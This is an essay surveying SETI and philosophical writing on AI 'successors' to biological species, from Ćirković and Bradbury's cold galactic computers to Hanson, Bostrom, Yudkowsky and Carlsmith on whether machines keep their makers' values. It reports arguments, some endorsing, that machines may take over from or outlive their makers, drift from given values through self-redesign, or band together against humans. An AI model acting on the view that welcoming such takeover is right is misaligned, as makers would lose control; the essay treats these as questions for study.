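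Her recent examples include Kurzweil's graphs, which plot historical milestones and extend the curve into the future. She called such graphs "mathematical master narratives". An author can choose milestones that fit the curve and dismiss the rest as noise. Because we know and care more about recent events, we also divide the recent past into more milestones, which makes change appear to speed up. Even if a curve is accurate, we cannot learn from it what caused the trend, so we cannot use it to predict whether the trend will continue on Earth or occur on another planet. This weakens Dick's argument where it relies on Kurzweil's forecasts, but not his estimates of the age of civilisations.

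Denning also challenged the belief that intelligent beings develop as much technology as they can. Durable human technology flourished only tens of thousands of years after our species appeared, probably because the climate had worsened and social life had changed. Many groups with the same abilities lived well with very few tools until recently. She cited a study suggesting that people took up farming and settled life only when environmental change had ruined ways of living they preferred. She found no uniform internal trend towards more complex technology across all human cultures.

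If she is right, a society that can build something will not necessarily build it, and Dick's "it will be improved" is too strong. A defender of Dick could answer that the principle does not need every society to follow the trend, only one that then overwhelms the others. Denning reports that many gathering and hunting communities kept their way of life until "political circumstances" forced them to change. That history fits Dick's warning about peril quite well, but those communities lost their way of life to stronger neighbours without agreeing to it.

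Denning did not want scientists to stop speculating. She rejected the historian George Basalla's suggestion that they were simply out of their depth, and thought that each discipline could catch the other's mistakes. In *Social Evolution* (2009), her chapter in Dick and Lupisella's volume, which also includes Dick's paper, she wrote that without extraterrestrial cases to compare with our own we are "philosophically and scientifically adrift". She called SETI's treatment of social evolution "quite distinctive and idiosyncratic", and explained that specialists don't agree on how societies evolve or why.

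She also had a moral reason for caution. Nineteenth-century scholars arranged human societies in stages from savagery through barbarism to civilisation, and their readers used these stages to justify the rule of supposedly advanced peoples over supposedly primitive ones. Her subject was human societies, but the Intelligence Principle also gives evolution a direction and places machines further along it than the species that made them. Dick used that ordering to predict which minds are most common, but people could easily start using it to decide which minds deserve the planet, especially if they already called the machines humanity.

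## How astronomers and philosophers used the successor idea, 2006 to 2023

Dick had advised astronomers to search away from planets as well as around them, which still left most of the sky to search. Three years later, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury, who had described hypothetical computers built around whole stars, tried to narrow the search.

### Computers at the edge of the Galaxy

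Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), took one idea from Dick's Intelligence Principle: advanced civilisations want to process information as efficiently as they can. Physics limits how well they can do it. Processing a bit costs a minimum amount of energy, and the minimum falls with the temperature of the surroundings into which the computer sheds its heat:

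I_max = ΔE / (k_B T ln 2)

I_max is the largest number of bits that energy ΔE can process, T is the absolute temperature, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A joule can process at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature (300 K) and thirty times as many at 10 K.

Ćirković and Bradbury expected advanced civilisations to migrate to a ring around the edge of the Milky Way. They offered this as a solution to the Fermi paradox, since most searches had looked elsewhere. Starlight warms solid objects, and most stars are in the inner Galaxy, so objects get colder towards the rim. Far outside the bright disc, a computer four times as far from the centre would be half as warm and could therefore do twice as much computing per joule. Supernovae are also rarer towards the rim, but matter is scarcer, which limits how far out a civilisation can usefully go.

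Seth Shostak disagreed in the SETI Institute's *The True Nature of Aliens*, a collection of papers from a symposium held in September 2015. He expected machines to settle near hot stars and black holes, where energy is plentiful. He argued that thermal efficiency depends on the ratio between the temperatures of the energy source and the surroundings, so slightly colder surroundings hardly matter to a machine that runs on starlight. This is true of an engine with a source at 6,000 K, where cooling the surroundings from 20 K to 10 K raises the share of heat it can turn into work only from 99.7 to 99.8 per cent. But each unit of that work can then process twice as many bits, which was Ćirković and Bradbury's point. Shostak's argument about the quantity of energy is stronger, because a machine beside a black hole might have so much that it could waste some. Both arguments assume that machines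 want to compute, but Shostak's would lead astronomers to search near strong energy sources, and Ćirković and Bradbury's would lead them to search colder regions.

Ćirković and Bradbury called their assumption about efficiency their paper's most controversial. They defended it by supposing that a civilisation will eventually devote itself to either pleasure or great accomplishments, and will want as much computing as possible in either case. A society that decided it had enough of both would be an exception.

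They also wrote that it was "not of key importance" whether such civilisations are computers or have computers. That is reasonable for an astronomer looking for cold machinery, but the distinction could matter to the machinery's makers, because it could determine whether they own it or have been replaced by it.

The palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach had divided the evolution of life on Earth into six "megatrajectories", each of which needed the previous one: the first cells' common ancestor, the spread of bacteria-like cells, complex single cells, bodies of many cells, life on land, and intelligence with technology. Ćirković and Bradbury proposed postbiological evolution as a possible seventh. They thought evolution would work differently in this stage because intelligent beings could choose improvements and pass them on directly, but it would not have to abandon living matter.

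The first six stages give little reason to expect the seventh to replace biological life, though numbering them can make replacement look like the natural next step. Bacteria are still everywhere three stages after complex cells arrived, and fish did not vanish when some of their relatives moved onto land. Many individual species did die out along the way, however. The sequence suggests that biological life would survive the seventh stage somewhere, but the species that starts that stage might not.

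### "Inventing our successors"

In 2006 these ideas were still marginal. Ćirković, in *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context*, complained that a leading recent review of SETI, 38 pages long, did not mention artificial intelligence. Among the developments he said SETI had ignored was the transhumanism of Moravec and Kurzweil, which he thought might amount to an open endorsement of the "postbiological paradigm".

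By 2015 the subject had become central. In his introduction to the SETI Institute collection, Shostak wrote that "we are engineering our successors", who would design their own superior "descendants". In his paper in the same collection, he reasoned much as Dick had and relied partly on Moravec's forecast of computing power. He stressed that machines would improve themselves faster than anyone can improve a living brain, and could repair themselves indefinitely.

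He later put it more personally to the science writer Jaime Green, in an excerpt from her 2023 book that The Daily Beast published as *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?* He told her that the most important thing people are doing this century is "inventing our successors", and that if aliens are "what we will become, then the aliens are machines". Inventing successors would make the machines our offspring or replacements, whereas people could become machines only through some kind of merger.

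In the SETI Institute collection, Shostak writes that nobody can hope to forecast the successors' interests, and that survival is the only aim it seems safe to assume. He assumes it because machines that did not keep themselves going would no longer be around for astronomers to find, billions of years into the history of the universe, not because they would inherit it. He is unsure whether they would even be curious. Biological beings need curiosity to discover the laws of nature and build transmitters, but machines that had solved every scientific puzzle might prefer endless entertainment. Air & Space Magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines* reports that he also imagined them simulating their ancestors, in a talk he admitted was "very speculative".

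He suggests that the first machine to appear in a region of space could stay ahead of all later ones, because it would already have gone through many generations of improvement. He mentions this only as a guide to where machines might be, but it also directly affects their makers, since a species whose machines came second might then depend on another species' successor for its future.

The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf, whom Green interviewed, did not think the machine era inevitable and called it one path that life might follow. Green objected that Dick had written of cultural evolution but described only technology. She would have included the arts and a society's growing ability to care for all its members in cultural evolution. By that measure, a civilisation could advance for a million years without building anything that replaced it.

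The physicist Paul Davies reached a conclusion much like Shostak's. In *The Eerie Silence* (2010), he suggested that an extraterrestrial intelligence might be a quantum computer with no interest in the physical world. In his paper in the SETI Institute collection, he called biological intelligence "but a transitory phase". He thought that a civilisation ten million years old would almost certainly be run by manufactured systems, the latest in a long series of designs.

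Davies argues that "emotion-bound" biological intelligence should be short-lived because it may destroy itself in a nuclear war or machines may outdo it. He does not say whether the machines would be free of the warlike tendencies that worried Sagan, or what would happen to the people they outdid.

He was also much less sure than Shostak that there is anyone to find. The chance of life starting on a suitable planet, f_l in the Drake equation, could be close to zero. Life's early start on Earth doesn't show that it starts easily, because intelligence takes so long to evolve that observers could exist only on a planet where life began early. The argument for machine successors therefore concerns only who runs the old civilisations if there are any, and humanity's own machines might be the first such successors.

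### From precursors to progeny

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, co-chaired the 2015 symposium with Davies. In *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic*, published in Nautilus that October, he wrote that a detected signal would probably come from a machine descended from organic beings, who "might still exist on their home planet, or might long ago have died out". Few authors in this literature say so explicitly that the makers might or might not survive. Rees added that if Earth's biosphere proved unique, humans would be important as the "transient precursor" of a culture dominated by machines.

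Writing alone again in 2021, Rees told readers of The Conversation that inorganic intelligence might overtake or transcend humans within a century or two, perhaps after a period of cyborgs. This could describe either a takeover or a merger, since "overtaken" suggests a rival and "transcended" could mean growth. He then called the machines an organic civilisation's "electronic diaspora". A diaspora is normally a scattered people that remembers its origins, but Rees does not claim that the machines would remember theirs. He wrote that we would have "absolutely zero idea" of a super-intelligent sender's intentions.

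Calling machines a civilisation's successors matters in the Drake equation because their lifetime can then count towards L, the length of time a civilisation is detectable. Rees estimated that an organic civilisation lasts millennia at most and its electronic diaspora billions of years. If the organic stage lasts 5,000 years and the machines last a billion, counting the machines makes L about 200,000 times longer without extending the organic stage.

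In 2023 Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio developed the idea in the Scientific American article *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They call the machines "electronic progeny" and say organic intelligence may be a brief phase before "the machines take over". They argue that long-lived machines do not make the Fermi paradox much worse. Natural selection made biological creatures competitive, but it would not shape posthuman evolution, so the machines need not be aggressive or expansionist and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives" for a billion years.

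Chrisantha Fernando of Google DeepMind, another speaker at the 2015 symposium, had given a reason to doubt this. He explained in the SETI Institute collection that selection acts on anything that multiplies, varies, and passes on its variations, including strings of code in a computer. He hoped to produce digital intelligence by starting open-ended evolution in software. Moravec had likewise expected selection to continue among machines that design their own descendants. A single machine that never reproduced might escape selection, and Rees suggested in 2021 that an alien intelligence could be one integrated mind.

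The quiet life also has to be nearly universal to explain an empty sky. If there were 500 machine civilisations and each had a 99 per cent chance of staying quiet, the chance that all of them stayed quiet would be less than 1 per cent. The suggestion is hard to reconcile with Rees and Livio's conclusion that we will not be able to understand the machines' motives, though they offer contemplation only as a possibility.

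They write that the posthuman future looks bleak if the machines have no inner life, but that if the machines are conscious, "we should surely welcome the prospect of their future hegemony". Consciousness would be a good reason to think that the machines' own lives matter. But we could infer little from it about how they would treat others or how they came to power, since every human conqueror has been conscious too.

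### Children who promote our goals

The astronomer Avi Loeb made the plainest claim of value inheritance in this period. His Scientific American essay *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence* appeared under a line suggesting that building our successors might be humanity's greatest achievement. Loeb thought our civilisation might destroy itself within centuries and that only relics launched into space would preserve its memory. He imagined transferring the "flame of consciousness" to AI avatars that would "promote our goals in the universe at large", as if they were our children. He rejected nostalgia for humanity's beginnings or its present stage.

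Loeb describes no method for giving the avatars our goals, or for keeping those goals in place once they leave. He says that AI systems could be made in the image of humans, as some religions say humans were made in the image of God. But in the same essay he describes people as prone to hubris and self-destruction, with the Nazi regime as his example. Avatars made in our image might inherit those traits. Loeb also does not say who would decide which human goals they should carry.

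Loeb also calls AI systems the ultimate winners of Darwin's survival of the fittest. But a system can outlast its competitors without promoting its makers' goals. Perhaps for this reason, Loeb adds near the end that AI might outsmart us within decades and that "caution will be required". He doesn't say what that caution would involve, and he follows the remark with a joke about AI systems getting tenure.

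James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis that living things help to regulate the Earth, took up the idea in *Novacene* (2019). According to the summary in *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures* (Tolley, 2020), Lovelock believed that intelligent robots, which he called cyborgs, would replace humans as our descendants and explore the Galaxy. He expected them to have their own reason for keeping life on Earth, since living things help to keep the planet cool and excessive heat would harm cyborgs as well as humans.

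This argument rests on shared interest, so it would work even if the robots had none of our values. Its weakness is that it gives the robots a reason to protect only whatever cools the planet most efficiently. Forests and plankton would qualify more easily than people, and robots that learned to cool the Earth with mirrors might not need any of them.

The table sets out what each author says on the points that matter to the makers.

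| Author and work | Relation named | Claim about values | Mechanism offered | Do the makers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ćirković and Bradbury, 2006 | A new stage of evolution; they may be computers or have them | Civilisations seek efficient computation | The Intelligence Principle | Plays no part in the argument |
| Davies, in the SETI Institute collection | A later phase that outsmarts humans | Silent | Silent | Silent |
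| Shostak, in the SETI Institute collection | Successors, begotten by biological brains | Only survival is safe to assume | Machines that did not survive could not be found | Silent |
| Lovelock, 2019 | Descendants who replace us | A shared interest in a cool Earth | Heat harms machines and living things alike | Tolley's summary mentions no agreement |
| Loeb, in Scientific American | Successors, "as if they were our children" | They promote our goals | Transfer of consciousness, by no stated method | Silent |
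| Rees, in The Conversation, 2021 | Diaspora; also takeover | Unknown, perhaps peaceful, perhaps expansionist | Silent | Silent |
| Rees and Livio, in Scientific American, 2023 | Progeny; also takeover | Unfathomable, though they need not be aggressive | Natural selection no longer applies | Silent; we should welcome conscious machines |

Family words appear in most rows, but only Loeb attaches to them a claim that the machines would pursue human goals.

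### Reading goals from the makers' biology

In her paper in the SETI Institute collection, the philosopher Susan Schneider accepted the main conclusion that the most advanced alien civilisations are probably artificial. Like Dick, she argued from the age of other civilisations and from how quickly humanity seems to be going from radio to artificial minds. She admitted that reasoning from humanity generalises from a single case, but thought it unwise to ignore the only case available.

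Engineers could write an artificial mind from scratch in countless ways, so such minds might have almost nothing in common. Schneider therefore concentrated on machines whose designers had copied or reverse-engineered the brains of a living species. She called them biologically inspired superintelligent aliens, or BISAs. The species they came from would have had to find food, avoid injury, reproduce, cooperate and compete. Schneider suspected that BISAs would often keep survival and reproduction among their final goals, and might even create simulated worlds full of artificial "children".

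She made a parallel argument about how BISAs would think. A moving animal needs to recognise a door from any angle, so its brain forms representations that do not depend on viewpoint. A finite brain can think an unlimited number of thoughts only by combining familiar parts according to rules. Machines copied from such brains would have little reason to discard these abilities, because they are useful to almost any mind, whatever its goals. The inference about goals is riskier, because a machine can usually function without motives such as its makers' fondness for their young.

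Goals would pass from makers to machines in this way only if the makers modeled the machines on their own brains and copied their motives too. Engineers who wanted only good eyesight might copy the visual system and leave out hunger, fear and love. The machines would also have to keep the copied motives through every later redesign. Schneider thinks they might, because a mind that cares about its own survival could see a fundamental change as a kind of death and limit itself to smaller improvements. That reasoning applies to sudden changes, but a machine that accepted only small improvements could still end up very different after a million of them.

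Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, had argued the opposite. He criticised futurists who imagined posthumans with astonishing powers but the old aims of spreading out and having many descendants. People have such drives because natural selection favoured them. An uploaded mind can copy itself easily and has no genes to pass on or infants to protect, so he thought most biological motives would become irrelevant. He therefore expected advanced civilisations to resemble compact city-states that perfect themselves at home, and saw little support for the usual picture of a galactic empire.

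But a motive can outlast the circumstances that produced it. People still crave sugar in cities where nobody has faced a famine for generations. An upload would begin with the scanned brain's cravings, even those that were no longer useful. Ćirković's argument is more persuasive for machines written from scratch, or for uploads redesigned so many times that little of the original brain remains.

Even if Schneider's inference succeeds, it doesn't settle whether the makers would be safe. She writes that BISAs might seek their own survival and reproduction, or "at least" those of the members of their society. This inherited drive to look after one's own would give the makers a good chance of survival if the machines counted them as members, but no protection if the machines counted only one another.

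### Schneider's dissent

Unlike most of the others, Schneider asked whether a postbiological existence would be desirable for our species. In her paper in the SETI Institute collection, she wrote that she had found no assessment of this question in the astrobiology literature. She noted that anyone who thinks about alien machines may also be thinking about our own descendants.

She set out her main objections in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020; first published in 2016). One is that an extraterrestrial machine could have goals that conflict with those of biological life. Programmers find it hard to specify moral principles without loopholes, and a superintelligent machine might rewrite them anyway. The extraterrestrial machine could also be far more intelligent and durable than any biological opponent, and its makers might have lost control of it long ago.

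This led her to oppose Active SETI, the deliberate sending of signals to other stars. Shostak wanted to transmit the whole internet. Schneider agreed with him that most superintelligences would probably ignore us, and asked in UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA* (2015) whether anyone would cross the universe to interact with an ant. But she thought even a 1 per cent chance of a harmful superintelligence was enough reason to stay silent. Supporters of Active SETI reply that our radio and radar signals are already detectable. Schneider answered that those signals are weak and soon fade into the background noise, unlike a powerful beam aimed at a star.

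Another objection is that the machines may not be conscious. In her chapter *Alien Minds*, Schneider judged that superintelligent aliens probably would be conscious, and in early 2015 she told UConn Today that intelligence without consciousness was possible but unlikely. She soon came to see the question as open, and the Nautilus essay gives several reasons for pessimism.

The chemical differences between silicon and carbon might matter to consciousness, as they seem to matter to life. Companies might also avoid building machines that feel, for fear of being accused of keeping robot slaves. A superintelligence might remove consciousness to save effort. Humans seem to need conscious attention mostly for unfamiliar tasks, while an experienced driver can follow a familiar road without thinking. A machine that had mastered every task might not need conscious attention for any of them.

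The last argument holds only if the machine has no unfamiliar tasks left, but a mind that explores a galaxy, meets rivals and keeps redesigning itself would surely encounter some. Companies can avoid making conscious machines only if they know what makes a machine conscious, and Schneider herself argues that nobody knows this.

She proposed learning more by replacing a part of a patient's brain involved in attention or memory with a silicon chip. The patient might lose some kind of experience, and engineers could then try another material. A report of such a loss would be real evidence, but a report of no loss would be much weaker evidence, for the same reason as in Moravec's operation.

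Schneider thought machine consciousness mattered partly because it could affect how machines see us. A machine that feels could recognise from its own experience that we feel too. She doubted that a machine without feelings, which would lack this starting point, would value biological minds as we do. Even a machine that recognised our feelings might not treat us well, just as people eat pigs despite knowing that they can suffer.

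Schneider also doubted that merging with machines would save the people who tried it. She illustrated this to UConn Today with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man with a brain tumour uploads his mind to live forever but wakes up still on the scanning table. He has already signed away his possessions to the copy, who claims to be the original.

The same doubt applies to a whole species. If an upload is only a copy, the inhabitants of a planet who all gladly uploaded, expecting to survive, would all have died. The machines would remember the inhabitants' childhoods as their own, and neither they nor a distant astronomer could tell that anyone had died.

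Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, questioned the popular idea that people must merge with AI to keep up with it. She said that cultures and individuals, not AI companies, should decide what form the mind takes. Cultural and individual decisions could conflict, since a culture might reject merger while some of its members wanted it, or embrace it and leave behind those who didn't.

At the end of the Nautilus essay, Schneider uses Moravec's term, writing that perhaps a benevolent species will choose to create "AI mindchildren" that can feel. Moravec had called intelligent machines our children because they would carry on our culture. Schneider suggests that machines that feel might exist only if someone deliberately made them.

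### What a telescope needs to know

An astronomer could fairly answer that her job does not include judging whether it is good for machines to succeed their makers. She needs to know what might be sending signals, from where, and for how long. If machines build most of the transmitters in the Galaxy, she should look where machines would be, whether their makers fared well or badly.

The practical argument is stronger still, because an astronomer could not tell from her instruments whether a civilisation was biological or machine. Tolley makes this point in a half-serious essay about machines that search for other machines. SETI looks for technology, and either kind of civilisation could produce a radio signal or a metal structure. He also considers other evidence that might help. Neatly bounded fields of a single crop would suggest biological inhabitants, though an advanced society might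 grow its food indoors. A lifeless planet with a transmitter would be the best evidence for machines, but the transmitter's builders might never have lived there, or something might have killed them along with all other life.

Even that planet would be ambiguous, because the transmitter could be the last working device of a dead civilisation or belong to robots controlled by living people around another star. Astronomers could also mistake a planet ruled by machines for one ruled by biological beings. Tolley imagines machines that have removed a biological population from power but let it live on as farmers. An astronomer who saw the fields and picked up the radio signals would probably conclude that the farmers had built the transmitters and were still in charge.

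The defence works well for Ćirković and Bradbury's search for cold computers, or for a survey that looks for waste heat around stars. It is weaker when the search depends on what the machines want. An astronomer who waits for a greeting assumes that the machines want to send one. Shostak doubted that they would and suggested looking for unexplained phenomena instead. Anyone who transmits a message is relying on a guess about how the machines will respond.

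Loeb recommended building our successors, and Rees and Livio said when we should welcome being ruled by them. Astronomers don't need this advice about Earth to search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and the people who would have to live with the result could reasonably ask for better evidence than a word like "progeny".

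## Whether successors would keep their makers' values

Avi Loeb expected AI avatars to promote human goals across the universe, but he didn't describe how to give them those goals. Since about 2008, philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued over whether this can be done. Few of them were thinking about extraterrestrials, but most of their arguments would apply to any species that builds machines cleverer than itself.

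### Reasons to expect inheritance

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, took up Moravec's phrase in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) and called future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape their own behaviour and that of their descendants. These were mostly DNA for billions of years, but he thinks most human genes in this wide sense have been cultural for at least the last ten thousand years. He argues that people want AIs that can share their world, so they are giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty. When those AIs help to build better ones, they will tend to pass these tendencies on.

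Moravec also relied on culture, but culture contains cruelty as well as kindness, so he needed conditioning modules to select between them. Hanson expects much of this selection to depend on the roles that machines fill. For example, a company that rents out software receptionists will keep a version that is patient with callers and scrap one that insults them. He adds that developers monitor and test AI agents frequently and in great detail. But buyers don't always want kindness, and a debt collector might pay extra for a machine that frightens people.

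Hanson's definition of genes also sets a low standard for inheritance. An AI receptionist that is patient only to avoid being replaced counts as carrying the gene for patience, because it behaves the right way. Its makers would probably want to know whether it would still be patient if nobody could replace it.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry compares AI systems to dogs in a passage that a reader quotes below a repost of Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals, but most dogs are friendly because breeders decide which ones have puppies. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to release and build upon, and they want friendly ones. Boudry considers an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, so one that escapes and chooses its own mates is feral. By that test, machines that design their own descendants on another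 planet are also feral, and their original developers' preference for friendly systems no longer protects anyone.

Cooperation might keep machines decent for longer, because it can benefit them even when nobody is in charge. Hanson expects legal and social incentives to restrain AIs much as they restrain people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2024 essay "Does AI Risk 'Other' the AIs?", objects that this assumes too much if the AIs hold most of the hard power. One of his readers replies that AIs need not side with one another against humans. Clever people could in principle gang up on everybody else, but they don't, because they don't see themselves as a single group. Another reader answers that this is reassuring only if many of the AIs are already well aligned, since conflict between AIs would do little for humans unless some of the AIs wanted to protect them.

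### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a machine would not necessarily behave well just because it was highly intelligent. His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and "final goal" to mean something an agent wants for its own sake. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

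Bostrom compared such a machine with a biological alien. Because the alien would have evolved, he would not be surprised if it cared about food, injury and its young, or resented neighbours who took more than their share. A machine need not care about any of these things. If he is right, the inhabitants of another planet might have more in common with us than with the machines they built.

Bostrom argues that even if morality is objective, a superintelligence might not discover moral truths or feel bound by them. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still plan excellently to satisfy it. Similarly, a machine could be superb at achieving its ends but lack whatever faculty is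 needed to recognise moral facts or act on them.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, and it gives little indication of which ones people will build. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower version that is closer to engineering. It argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, that people who can build human-level AI could give it a very wide range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they build directly or indirectly. This version is still compatible with makers knowing what they want and being able to build it.

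Bostrom described two ways a machine's makers might make its goals predictable. Competent designers could give it the goals they intended, or engineers could copy a person's brain so that the machine inherited that person's motives. He warned that the copying process or later enhancement could easily corrupt those motives. He also thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values.

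He wrote this before developers began training their leading models on enormous amounts of human writing. That writing includes a great deal about kindness and justice, so describing human values to a machine has become much easier. Making the machine act on the description is still a separate task.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a civilisation millions of years older and more intelligent than ours would not necessarily be kinder. The probes Allen Tough described, which help young civilisations, would need a reason to help besides their intelligence.

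### A future with one value missing

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine missing a few of its makers' values could be almost as bad as one missing all of them. He wrote that a future worth having requires "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals.

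Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He imagines a mind with nearly every human value except the wish to avoid repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of helping a friend but doesn't care whether the friend exists, so it fills the universe with false satisfaction. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure the third is possible.

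The first example is uncomfortably close to Moravec's plan to delay boredom after uploading. If he delayed it a little too long, the upload might be perfectly content with very little.

How bad a missing value is depends on how values combine. Suppose that a good future has ten ingredients and that each gets a score from 0 to 1. If the worth of the whole is the average score, a future that lacks one ingredient completely is still 90 per cent as good as a perfect one. If the scores multiply, a single zero makes it worthless, and even ten scores of 0.9 give only

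0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Yudkowsky believes that at least some ingredients of value are so essential that losing any one of them would leave nothing of value. This is plausible for consciousness, since joy that nobody feels is hardly joy. It is less clear for boredom. A universe in which somebody lives the same wonderful afternoon forever seems a terrible waste, but many people would not call it worthless.

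The argument also depends on the flawed mind being able to arrange everything to suit itself. If a thousand kinds of machine shared a galaxy, each missing a different value, none could fill the galaxy with a single repeated experience, and the result might be varied. Competition among them could cause other problems, as Bostrom argued about uploads.

Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind wouldn't need the human kind of boredom. Some readers think it would have to get bored, because creatures that never try anything new miss opportunities. He replies that a machine with ten possible activities could try each a hundred times and then repeat the best. Over a million turns, it would spend 0.1 per cent of its time exploring. If the world never changed, the machine might lose nothing by this, but people would find its life unbearable.

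He also answers the charge that he is being provincial, and that a galaxy full of strange minds with strange interests would be fine even if it contained nothing human. He says he would welcome such a galaxy, but he argues that the wish for variety and wonder is itself a human value, and that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will not produce variety for onlookers. This is a good reply to anyone who expects variety and wonder to appear by themselves. It is less effective against a view like Hanson's, that many different kinds of evolved or designed mind would enjoy their lives.

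### Would human descendants do better?

In a review of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Hanson paraphrases their argument that we can infer little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how training or natural selection shaped it. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, for example, but nobody could have predicted from this that they would invent sucralose, a sweetener with hardly any food value. In his paraphrase, they conclude that we can't predict what powerful AIs will want, and that most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would condemn our biological descendants, because selection and culture will change them too.

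He doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, and he doubts that training tells us nothing about later behaviour. He also questions the assumption that people can influence AIs only at the beginning, since people might observe and reward the AIs' behaviour for a long time.

Falk Lieder, a commenter on the repost, thinks the sweetener example is evidence that prediction is possible. An animal can't measure nutrition directly, so it evolved a detector for sweetness, and anyone who knew how crude the detector was could have foreseen that something would fool it. Engineers might foresee similar failures in AI systems and prevent them. Erich Grunewald replied that this works for sweeteners but not for poetry, chess or monasticism. Both points seem right. An engineer who knew that a robot recognised distress by the sound of crying could predict that a recording would fool it, but might have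 no idea how the robot would spend a century of free time.

In his 2023 essay *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that human values will drift. He notes that anthropologists have found people to be very adaptable and that cultures have changed greatly over 100,000 years, and he expects technological and economic change to speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our descendants would then soon have values very unlike ours, and they might be powerful while we were still alive. Hanson concludes that a person who fears changed machines but not changed grandchildren is partial to their own kind. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes the fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change that our ignorance makes worse.

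Katja Grace, an AI researcher, linked to a recorded conversation with Hanson in a post titled *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*. One commenter caricatured Hanson as arguing that we should be fairly relaxed about machines murdering us in the next decade, because future humans would not preserve our values anyway. Another replied that Hanson expects AIs to start out somewhat human-like and to keep many human features even after becoming very strange. This commenter added that earlier humans would not have endorsed how their descendants' values changed, which is important because a long history of such change doesn't make it welcome.

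Hanson's critics commonly answer that the amount and speed of change matter. According to Hanson, most of those who responded to his 2023 essay presumed that even greatly changed humans would still share far more of our values than AIs would, but they could hardly explain why. Biology offers an explanation. Sparta and a Quaker village had very different cultures, but the people in both felt pain, ate together and mourned their dead. Culture can change people a lot, but they will probably go on caring about food, company and their children. A machine's designers need not build in any of these traits. Hanson thinks culture makes people almost as pliable as AIs, and he may be right about the very long run, when our descendants could redesign their own biology.

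Hanson is also untroubled by how fast values might change, because he doesn't see why clock time should matter more than the number of events the creatures experience. If machines live through a thousand years of history in one year, their values may have changed no faster, as they experience it, than ours did between 1000 and 2000. This is reasonable from the machines' point of view. But it matters to a woman of seventy whether the society that pays her pension changes as much in ten years as it once did in a thousand, a pace Hanson considers possible. Parents can also argue with their children about the way things are going, and sometimes win, but they would have little chance if their children's descendants settled the argument within a day.

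Carlsmith agrees with Hanson that the drift of human values is an uncomfortable subject, but he doubts that it helps the case for machines. If our great-grandchildren's values would horrify us even after careful thought, he argues, that is a reason to try to influence their values too, not a reason to stop worrying about AIs. He also rejects the common remark that we should be glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Almost anyone is glad to have been created with the values they have, and beings who loved causing pain would be glad that nobody had interfered with theirs.

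Carlsmith prefers to ask whether the ancient Greeks would be glad of how values have changed since, if they understood everything that had happened. Aristotle defended slavery, but on a hopeful view of history, somebody could explain to him why it is wrong, and he would come to agree that preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Some drift in values would then count as progress, because the earlier generation would approve of it after reflection. Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed.

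The test also applies to successors. A species might be happy for its machines to abandon some of its customs if they did so for reasons it would accept on reflection. It would have much less reason to be proud if the customs disappeared because they took up memory, or because machines without them made more copies of themselves.

Fear of difference is not always prejudice. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who differs from you in that he likes to murder people. The people most worried about AI are mostly willing to care about the welfare of machines, and they don't mind that machines are made of silicon. Calling their worry partiality assumes that machines will be no more dangerous than people, which is what the two sides disagree about.

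### A thousand redesigns

The argument about drift has so far relied on words like "fast" and "far". Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on small differences in reliability. Suppose that a species gives its machines a rule against taking inhabited land, and that the machines then redesign themselves again and again. If each redesign keeps the rule with probability p, and each is independent of the others, the chance that a lineage still has the rule after n redesigns is

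P = pⁿ.

| Chance of keeping the rule each time | After 100 redesigns | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | Effectively zero |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An engineer who tested a single redesign would find it very hard to tell 99 per cent reliability from 99.9 per cent.

Astronomers are interested in much longer periods. One redesign per century for a billion years makes ten million redesigns. For the rule to have a 50% chance of surviving them all, the chance of losing it in each redesign could be no more than about one in 14 million.

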